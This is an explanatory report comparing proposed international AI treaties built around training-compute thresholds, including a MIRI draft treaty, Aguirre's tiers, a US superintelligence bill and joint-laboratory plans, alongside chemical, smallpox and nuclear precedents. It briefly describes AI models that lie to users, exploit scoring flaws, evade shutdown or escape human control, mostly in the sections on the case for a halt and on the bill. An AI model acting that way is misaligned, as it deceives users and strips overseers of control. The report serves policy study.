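# How an international AI treaty could allow safe development above its limits

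## What a compute threshold is and why a treaty might allow work above it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation ("compute") above which special rules apply to training an AI model. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international treaties around such thresholds because they worry that AI far more capable than people could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Developers would carry on largely as they do now below the threshold, but above it they would have to stop or work under strict conditions. Few of the drafts ban all work above the threshold, and they disagree about who may do that work and what they must show beforehand.

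### How people measure a training run

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, up to trillions of them, called weights or parameters. A computer sets these numbers by running the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output. This computation is called a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines the term broadly, to include both the first long pass over general data (pre-training) and any later change to the numbers (post-training). Prompting a finished model doesn't count, because it doesn't change the numbers.

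Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as much. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses total FLOP as a rough guide to a model's abilities, and FLOP per second as a guide to how large a training run a cluster of chips could manage.

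Scher and colleagues illustrate the scale with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, it has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Scher and colleagues chose their limits so that an owner could keep up to sixteen such chips without monitoring, but would need two years of uninterrupted running to reach the size that the treaty forbids. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

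*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports disagreement over whether a model's compute total should cover only pre-training or also later improvement and everyday use. Scher and colleagues address part of this with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, and no treaty could recall them, though it could still forbid large modifications.

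### Why arithmetic stands in for ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they don't because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests on the finished model come too late for a rule that aims to keep a dangerous model from existing. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that no one thought to test for.

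A developer knows roughly how much computation a planned training run will use, and models trained with more computation tend to perform better, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". Scholefield and colleagues adopt the description of a compute threshold as an "initial filter", which identifies models that deserve a closer look but does not establish whether they are dangerous.

Compute is also practical to limit because it depends on physical goods from very few suppliers, and governments can monitor such a supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

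Compute is an imperfect stand-in. Scaling laws are observed regularities that are not guaranteed to hold, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that efficient training on modest hardware can separate a model's size from its risk. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the draft treaties generally allow the threshold to be revised. But the alternatives look worse for this purpose. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute, data quality has no standard measure, and there is no good way to quantify a model's architecture.

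### The proposed lines

Andrea Miotti wrote two of the earliest proposals, though Scholefield and colleagues credit both to Miotti and Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) supplies a treaty text, and *Taking control* (2023) sets out the policy around it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries, which would oversee their own developers. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause on general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would set up a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues give the thresholds for the Bilge and Trager proposals.

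| Proposal or law | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | 10²¹ | Developers must show safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on development and use |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Developers report the run in advance and need inspectors' written approval |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may develop models |
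| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban for everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Developers work under national licensing rules that meet international standards |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Training only with a guarantee of safety |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the provider, and no ban |

Proposals for a ban or a monopoly set thresholds from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredfold range. Laws have tended to set higher thresholds and impose lighter requirements. The EU has imposed duties above its threshold since August 2025. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

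*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares possible thresholds with the frontier, the most capable general models of the day, which it placed at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁴ was then the most cautious option but might burden harmless work, while 10²⁶ would allow models with abilities that are hard to predict. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious threshold because, they argue, no one knows at what size models become dangerous, and a threshold that is too high could do far more damage than one that is too low. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below the current maximum.

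Developers publish few figures, so the compute used to train real models must be partly estimated. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.5, from 2024, at 5 × 10²⁵. PauseAI offers its line as one test of whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4, but the line is less than half this estimate for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, respectively.

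The best available estimate of the computation used to train the models of late 2026 is an extrapolation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that pace held after April 2025, the largest training runs now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the upper limit in both their draft and Miotti's. This figure is rough, but even if it is ten times too high, the largest runs are still about a hundred times over the limit. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid new models of a size that leading developers had already passed by 2023. Nearly all the training those developers now do for new frontier models would be above the threshold, so it could continue only if the treaty's rules on exceptions allowed it.

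### Free, supervised, and forbidden or reserved

Miotti's policy paper has the clearest version of a layout that recurs, with variations, across the drafts. It divides AI development into three zones.

In the lowest tier, developers need no permission. Miotti thinks most AI work with concrete uses belongs here, since a system for detecting cancer or trading shares needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

In the middle zone, developers may go ahead under supervision. Miotti would make them prove to a regulator that the risk stays acceptably low, whereas company policies at the time left testers to prove danger. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a developer would submit all training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP, for review before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from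 an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying behaviour. Supervision would also keep that body informed about how much developers can now get out of a run of a given size.

The drafts differ on the top zone, and even Miotti's two texts do not quite agree. The policy paper reserves the zone for a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across a wide range of tasks). The treaty text bans development above the line with no such exception. It describes a future agency that would research powerful systems and could lift the ban given "compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Bilge reserves a band for a joint laboratory and prohibits everything above that band.

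Other proposals have fewer zones. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a single compute threshold, with rigorous audits above it and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development.

### Reasons to leave a way up

One reason to allow some work above the threshold is that a flat ban would give up useful applications of AI, although it would be simpler to write and probably simpler to police. Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest regime in the table, list the loss of beneficial abilities among its drawbacks, along with losses to industry and financial markets. They would let the technical body authorise exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, some of them above the 10²⁴ threshold. The preamble to Miotti's treaty likewise acknowledges the benefits that advanced AI could bring once people know how to develop and govern it safely. How much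 a ban would give up depends on how many of those benefits existing models and narrow systems can supply, since most drafts leave both largely unrestricted.

Safety research may also need strong models, because anyone who wants to learn how to control a very capable system will eventually want one to study. Miotti gives this task to the consortium, which could develop tests and safeguards without a commercial race. Scher and colleagues are sceptical. They write that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Moving the work to a new institution would not supply the missing knowledge. They see a similar problem with hoping that AI systems will do the safety research themselves, because the systems most likely to succeed are also more dangerous to build. Yet their own draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. The disagreement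 is therefore about how much safety research can be done on existing models, and neither side has shown how much that is.

The remaining reason is political, since a treaty needs the countries that could break it to join and stay, and permitted work gives them a reason to stay. Scher and colleagues propose giving members access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses. Miotti proposes offering members technical expertise and restricting chip exports to countries outside the treaty. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, proposes access to safe models to weaken the incentive to race. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to adopt an agreement if inspection methods let permitted work continue.

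The model for this bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, whose preamble affirms that the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties. The treaty has 191 parties, but it failed to stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, or North Korea, which signed and left, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat such precedents as proof that a mechanism is feasible, but not as a guarantee that it will work for AI, which seems right. Each permission also carries a risk, because a party could use it to hide prohibited work.

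### The situation in December 2026

The strongest public models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. No binding treaty limits the training of such models. The EU imposes duties on developers of large models, and the UK tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

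Proposals for what a treaty should allow above its compute threshold fall into four groups. A near-total halt would ban all work above the threshold except specific activities that a treaty body authorises. A joint project would reserve all such work for one organisation that several states run together. A licensing system would let several developers continue, under conditions that auditors check and with licences that the authorities can withdraw. Speed limits would let developers keep working above the threshold but restrict how quickly they may move on to more capable models.

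## A near-total halt with authorised exceptions

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most complete proposal for a near-total halt, a draft treaty under which the halt could last for decades. The reasons for the ban also determine how wide an exception can safely be.

### The case for stopping first

Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can read a goal from the weights or edit them to insert one. Scher and colleagues call the inner workings of these systems "effectively opaque to human observers". They argue that developers are failing even at problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still trick models into producing output developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and they lie to users. If developers can't prevent these failures in systems that people can still correct, they have little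 reason to expect success with an uncorrectable superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because setting it too high might be a permanent mistake. Governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but they may find out that a limit is too high only through a catastrophe. A version of this argument doesn't depend on extinction. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs a copy as well as everyone who trains a new one, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on running models to be much more invasive than controls on training.

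"A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," Scher and colleagues write. That figure rests on opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. A rough figure is enough for the argument as long as it isn't tiny, since the nuclear industry already guards against risks that Scher and colleagues consider hundreds of times less likely. But the argument also depends on how far a halt would lower the risk, which the survey doesn't estimate. Scher and colleagues admit that a secret project might evade the treaty, and that leaders might one day have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the halt.

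They want the halt to be global and long. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to stop but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, so they would keep the halt until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and other conditions are met.

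Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team to do this, which it later disbanded, and Anthropic has made it a key focus. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They worry that the most useful systems would also be the most dangerous to build. They add that early human-level systems would have to be either aligned already or controllable enough to do useful work against their own aims. They consider both unlikely and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

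This reply assumes that a model's usefulness for research and its danger rise together, which may be wrong. A model could be very good at finding flaws in other models without being able to escape human control, and people can often check results they could not have found themselves. However, alignment results are harder to check than mathematical proofs because they are supposed to hold for systems that don't exist yet.

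Researchers could keep using their existing models during a halt. If governments adopted the draft at the end of 2026, alignment researchers would have models far stronger than those of 2025 to use for as long as they liked, but they couldn't train even stronger ones.

The same progress also creates a problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues meant the halt to come before AI could substantially automate AI research. After that point, models running on permitted chips might find training methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed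 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that is right, enforcing a halt adopted now would require policing the work of existing models much more closely than Scher and colleagues planned.

### How the draft controls training

Article IV sets out a procedure for applying the draft's three thresholds: 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²³ for further training of a finished model, and 10²⁴ for the general ban.

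A developer would first have to count the planned computation, including any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and any practice against copies of the model. The developer would have to report the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic wouldn't reduce the total. All training of a model that existed before the treaty would be subject to the 10²³ threshold.

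For a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer's government would report to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency. The agency's staff would get supervised access to all the code and data. The draft requires safeguards for sensitive material such as health records and trade secrets. If the government doesn't give the staff enough access, the agency can refuse the run.

The American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre then check the code against the approved list of techniques, and either can refuse to sign or demand changes. A new method is therefore forbidden until the agency adds it to the list, even in a run far below 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in the code as evidence of forbidden research.

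During training, the developer may make small changes that the agency approved in advance, but must report each one. The agency can ask for the final model and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If a run is worrying, the agency can pause it and every other run of the same kind until it considers them safe.

The agency's head, the Director-General, can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus.

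One definition in the draft makes these rules much stricter by presuming that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained an oversized model without permission couldn't defend itself by showing that the model was meant for work on cancer. According to MIRI, other countries could respond with sanctions and asset restrictions or, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

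### Two training runs under the draft

Paragraph 4 of Article IV allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and any other activity that the Director-General deems safe. The technical body would oversee runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs could be presumed approved. Either member of the Executive Council can veto an exception.

Suppose a French company wants to train a new general model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This would take 1,000 H100 chips about six days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The run is below the ban's threshold, so it needs no exception. The French government reports it, and the American and Chinese inspectors must both sign before it starts. The technical body can pause it after that. If the company instead used the same computation to further train an openly released model from 2025, the run would be illegal because it would use five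 times the 10²³ FLOP limit for such training.

Now suppose the company wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same cluster about two months. The technical body must first authorise an exception, and either the United States or China may veto it. The run is also above 10²² FLOP, so on a natural reading the ordinary steps still apply, including the signatures of both inspectors. Each power could block the model either in the Council or at the data centre. France could refuse to allow the run on its territory, but it couldn't make the United States or China agree to it. Article IV sets no deadline for a decision, and a power that refuses doesn't have to give reasons.

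An exception stands in the Council unless a member objects, but the run stops if no one acts at the data centre. Article IV doesn't specify whether an inspector could refuse a smaller medical run that already has the technical body's presumption of approval.

### What separates a medical model from a general one

Article IV doesn't define medical technology. The Director-General has to judge whether the activity is safe, but the draft gives no test for safety. The rules on research offer a little more guidance, since MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as permitted narrow applications. Diagnosis from a scan is narrow, but scientific discovery could cover almost anything a general model does well.

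A medical model that takes enough compute to need the exception is probably a general model. As Miotti observed, a system for detecting cancer needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so most medical models would never need the exception. A developer who does need it has probably trained the model on a vast amount of general text so that it can talk to patients, read journals and reason about unusual cases. The exception would therefore be easy to grant mostly for narrow models, which don't need it.

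Some biology models are candidates for an exception. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used just over 10²⁴ FLOP by its developers' count. A model like this learns from protein data rather than from the whole internet, and nobody expects it to plan an escape from human control. But it might help someone design a dangerous protein, and the developers removed data on viruses and toxins before training the version they released openly. Narrow models are much less likely than general ones to escape control, but people could still misuse them, so the Director-General would have to judge both risks.

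Inspectors would have good evidence for that judgement because they would see all the code and data. They could check whether the data contains anything beyond scans or protein sequences and whether the model can produce anything beyond a diagnosis or a structure. They could also test checkpoints for abilities unrelated to medicine, such as writing software.

They would find it harder to establish what the model could be retrained to do. Anyone with a copy could retrain it with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, which would take about a week on the sixteen chips the draft leaves unmonitored. That probably wouldn't matter for a model of X-rays, but a week might be plenty to turn a medical assistant built on general text to other work. A sensible exception would therefore set conditions on who holds the weights and where. Paragraph 4 requires "oversight" from the technical body but doesn't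 mention the weights.

The exception for safety evaluations is riskier still. Researchers who want to study a dangerous ability may need a model that has it, and limits on data or output would not make such a model narrow. If the technical body authorised a large general model for evaluation, it would approve the kind of training run that the treaty exists to prevent. If it refused, as Scher and colleagues could reply it would, this part of the exception would cover little beyond tests on existing models.

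Even a safe model needs the consent of two rival governments. Either might refuse because approval would let a competitor's engineers gain experience with large training runs. Refusing also has few consequences for a government, since the patients who might have benefited are mostly unknown and often live elsewhere. A government would be more likely to agree if it received a copy of the finished model or expected to apply for its own exception the following year. Such bargaining could keep the exception in use, though approvals might then depend more on relations between Washington and Beijing than on safety.

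Supporters of a halt can accept an exception that is rarely granted, because they think wrongly refusing an application would deprive the world of a useful medical tool, while wrongly granting one could cause an existential catastrophe. This reasoning is convincing for general models but much weaker for a protein model, where the worst plausible outcome is misuse and specific safeguards against misuse exist.

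### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a looser prohibition in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its appendixes describe a cap on training of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit and roughly the size of the largest runs today. A second cap would limit running a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the full rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues have no comparable second cap.

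Aguirre sorts systems below the caps by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, strong generality if it can do many things it was not specifically trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The requirements increase with the number of strong properties. Many requirements involve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

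| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability and a permanent kill switch |
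| RT-4 | Over either cap | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Aguirre's example of strong intelligence without generality, so it would be in RT-1. A protein model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably also be in RT-1, and its developer could train it without asking for permission. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the same model would need the consent of two governments. A medical assistant that was general, expert and able to act alone would be in RT-3, as would the strongest agents of late 2026, unless those agents already exceed the caps.

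Systems in RT-4 might never become lawful. An international agency could raise the caps if that were safe, and Aguirre suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for a large general model, and it's unclear whether anyone can. The agency could also lower the caps as training methods improve.

A practical weakness of Aguirre's scheme is that a developer must know a model's tier before training starts, and so must predict how intelligent and autonomous the model will be. Scher and colleagues limit compute instead to avoid this problem.

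A developer can train a small model on the output of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. Scher and colleagues count only the computation that adjusts the new model's own parameters, so a distilled model could stay under their threshold. Their inspectors would see the data, though, and the technical body could leave distillation off the approved list. Aguirre closes the gap by adding the larger model's training to the total.

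### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply a similar idea within the United States. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers "advanced" systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one.

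During this pause, developers could keep training models below 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. People could also keep using advanced models that companies had already released. The bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Work on advanced systems could resume once the rules were in place, so for most large models the bill amounts to a pause followed by licensing. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

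Superintelligence would stay permanently illegal, as would any system with a "precursor" trait. This second ban could cover most of what the pause leaves lawful. Reason reports that the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* from the Hong Kong news site HK01.

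The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models can automate research and break into computers. An article in *Reason* that is hostile to the bill concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use, and its argument is sound if the sponsors' description is accurate. The sponsors might answer that a developer could remove the forbidden ability, since *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, gives the new department the job of supervising such removals. Removal could work for a tendency to resist shutdown, but it seems much less plausible for skill at AI research, which overlaps heavily with general programming skill.

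The word "possess" could also affect safety research, because a laboratory that kept a model to study how it evades shutdown would possess a system with a forbidden trait. Scher and colleagues do mention safety evaluations among their exceptions.

The definition of superintelligence also makes a large difference. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard, the bill as introduced covers AI that surpasses people across most fields. The best models of late 2026 might already meet the first definition, but it is more debatable whether they meet the second.

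The bill remains in committee. The Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but HK01 reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, so the president could veto the bill even if Congress passed it. Casar has also suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors.

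### Nerve agents, smallpox and nuclear explosions

Governments have written narrow exceptions into bans on other dangerous things. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits chemical weapons but allows small amounts of the chemicals on its strictest list, Schedule 1, which includes sarin, VX and mustard agents. Part VI of its Verification Annex permits them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may run one main production facility, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it. One of the listed nitrogen mustards, chlormethine, is also a cancer drug, so patients benefit from the medical exception.

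This exception has held up fairly well. In the best-known breach of the convention, international investigators held Syria responsible for a sarin attack in 2017, four years after it joined. They linked the sarin to the country's old weapons stockpile, which Syria had not fully given up, rather than to a permitted laboratory.

The convention can rely on quantity limits because a few grams are enough to test an antidote but far too little for a military campaign. A compute treaty can't do the same, because an exception above its threshold is by definition for a run larger than the treaty normally allows. Limiting the number of models wouldn't help either, since whoever has the weights of one can copy them.

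Smallpox is a closer parallel, because a virus can copy itself too. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries gave up or destroyed their samples until only two official collections remained, in the United States and Russia. A WHO committee reviews proposed experiments on the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories. The research contributed to tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that American regulators approved in 2018. Neither collection has caused a known outbreak since 1980.

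Other parts of the record are worse. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, described how the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s while it was an official custodian of the virus. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health. Canadian researchers later rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA. They didn't need the committee's approval because its rules cover smallpox, not horsepox. The WHO's member states first planned to destroy the last smallpox stocks in the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed it, and the two countries that hold the virus are among those opposed to destroying it. The United States and China would be in a similar position under Scher and colleagues' draft, because they would control the exceptions and also lead in AI development.

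Nuclear negotiators faced a problem similar to that of the medical model. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, a cap that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their thresholds. The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, and the two countries had to decide whether those could be larger. But civilian devices and weapons relied on the same technology, so a big "peaceful" explosion could have doubled as a weapons test. In a second treaty, in 1976, they set the same limit for each civilian explosion. A group of explosions could total more than that if the other side could verify the size of each one.

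## One joint international project above the threshold

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, two rival governments would judge each application for an exception. A joint project would avoid these case-by-case decisions by assigning all work above the threshold to one shared institution in advance. Companies and individual governments would face much the same ban as under a halt, but the shared institution could continue the work.

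### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) explain in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* how the consortium in Miotti's policy paper would work. They say it would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

Exclusivity means nobody outside the consortium could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Member countries would order cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring because providers already track the size of their customers' jobs, but that covers only developers who rent. Some companies and governments have their own data centres, so members would also keep a directory of AI chips and restrict chip exports to countries that stay out. In some versions, outside researchers could use the consortium's computers remotely while it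 monitored their work.

To put safety first, the consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, rather than immediately training a larger one. It would redesign them until researchers could understand them and set firm limits on what they can do. After proving a model safe at that level, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence that safer designs will work. One candidate they mention is "cognitive emulation", which tries to make a system's limits predictable by copying the way people reason.

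Successful safety research could be dangerous to publish. Suppose the consortium found a way to match GPT-4's abilities with a much smaller opaque model. That would be progress inside the laboratory, because less of the system would be opaque. But anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models might get a far more capable system. The consortium would therefore vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

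For security, the consortium would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into groups that each know only part of the work. It would monitor their lives outside the laboratory and bar them from similar projects after they leave. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret. It is a poor example because the project kept its secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The consortium would find it harder to keep secrets because rival states would be members.

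The collective feature is in tension with the other three. Any country could join and share the benefits, and wide membership would make the ban on outside training more effective. However, each new member would bring in people who might leak the research. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the ban to many countries but limit the most sensitive work to a few people. They expect the first products to be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, with general models later if the consortium judges its systems safe enough. They also consider replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might make faster progress on safety but would be harder to guard.

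Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might first ban large training runs at home, and that those bans could grow into a treaty.

### Other versions of the joint laboratory

Bilge's 2023 proposal also limits the joint institution. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its Joint AI Safety Laboratory would study alignment and develop models, but it could not use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train one. That is just above the estimated compute used to train GPT-4 and about one-fortieth of what today's largest runs likely use, so companies passed the limit some time ago. The laboratory could do useful safety research on models within the limit, but it couldn't replace the companies at the frontier.

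*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses risk instead of compute to define which systems only a joint laboratory could develop or run. It proposes a broad treaty to which states would add specific agreements, called protocols. A protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence. Only the joint laboratory could develop or run systems in the third tier, where the risk is serious but tolerable. Systems in the top tier, where the risk is unacceptable, would be banned for everyone, including the laboratory, until better safeguards existed.

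The laboratory would need authorisation even for systems in its own tier. A technical agency would recommend the work, and a political council would have to find that the possible benefits to the world justify it. The laboratory would also run the finished models, so the public might receive a vaccine design or a proof without ever using the model that produced it. The plan's weak point is sorting systems into tiers by risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which might put most frontier work in the top tier.

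In a later paper, *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for ways to run such an institution. They also plan for leaks of sensitive research and for threats to global security that the AI lab might detect.

Miotti and Bilge had each already proposed a joint institution when they wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with two other authors. Under their plan, countries would first adopt laws that keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would then keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. One of these would be a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). GUARD would be exempt from the limits on ordinary developers but still subject to the twenty-year ban on superintelligence. One reader's comment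 on the plan suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions, as companies do, so that the AI industry would be more willing to accept it.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project that would sell shares and aim to eventually build superintelligence. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it is specific enough to check, which is rare in this field.

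Forethought's plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought points out that a small group of countries can agree faster than a large one, as happened with Intelsat. A mostly Western group founded it in 1964 and let other countries buy in later. Votes were in proportion to investment, and the United States at first held 61% through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. Comsat also managed the satellites. Forethought's plan copies most of this, with a few founders, an American majority, votes in proportion to investment, and private companies doing the technical work.

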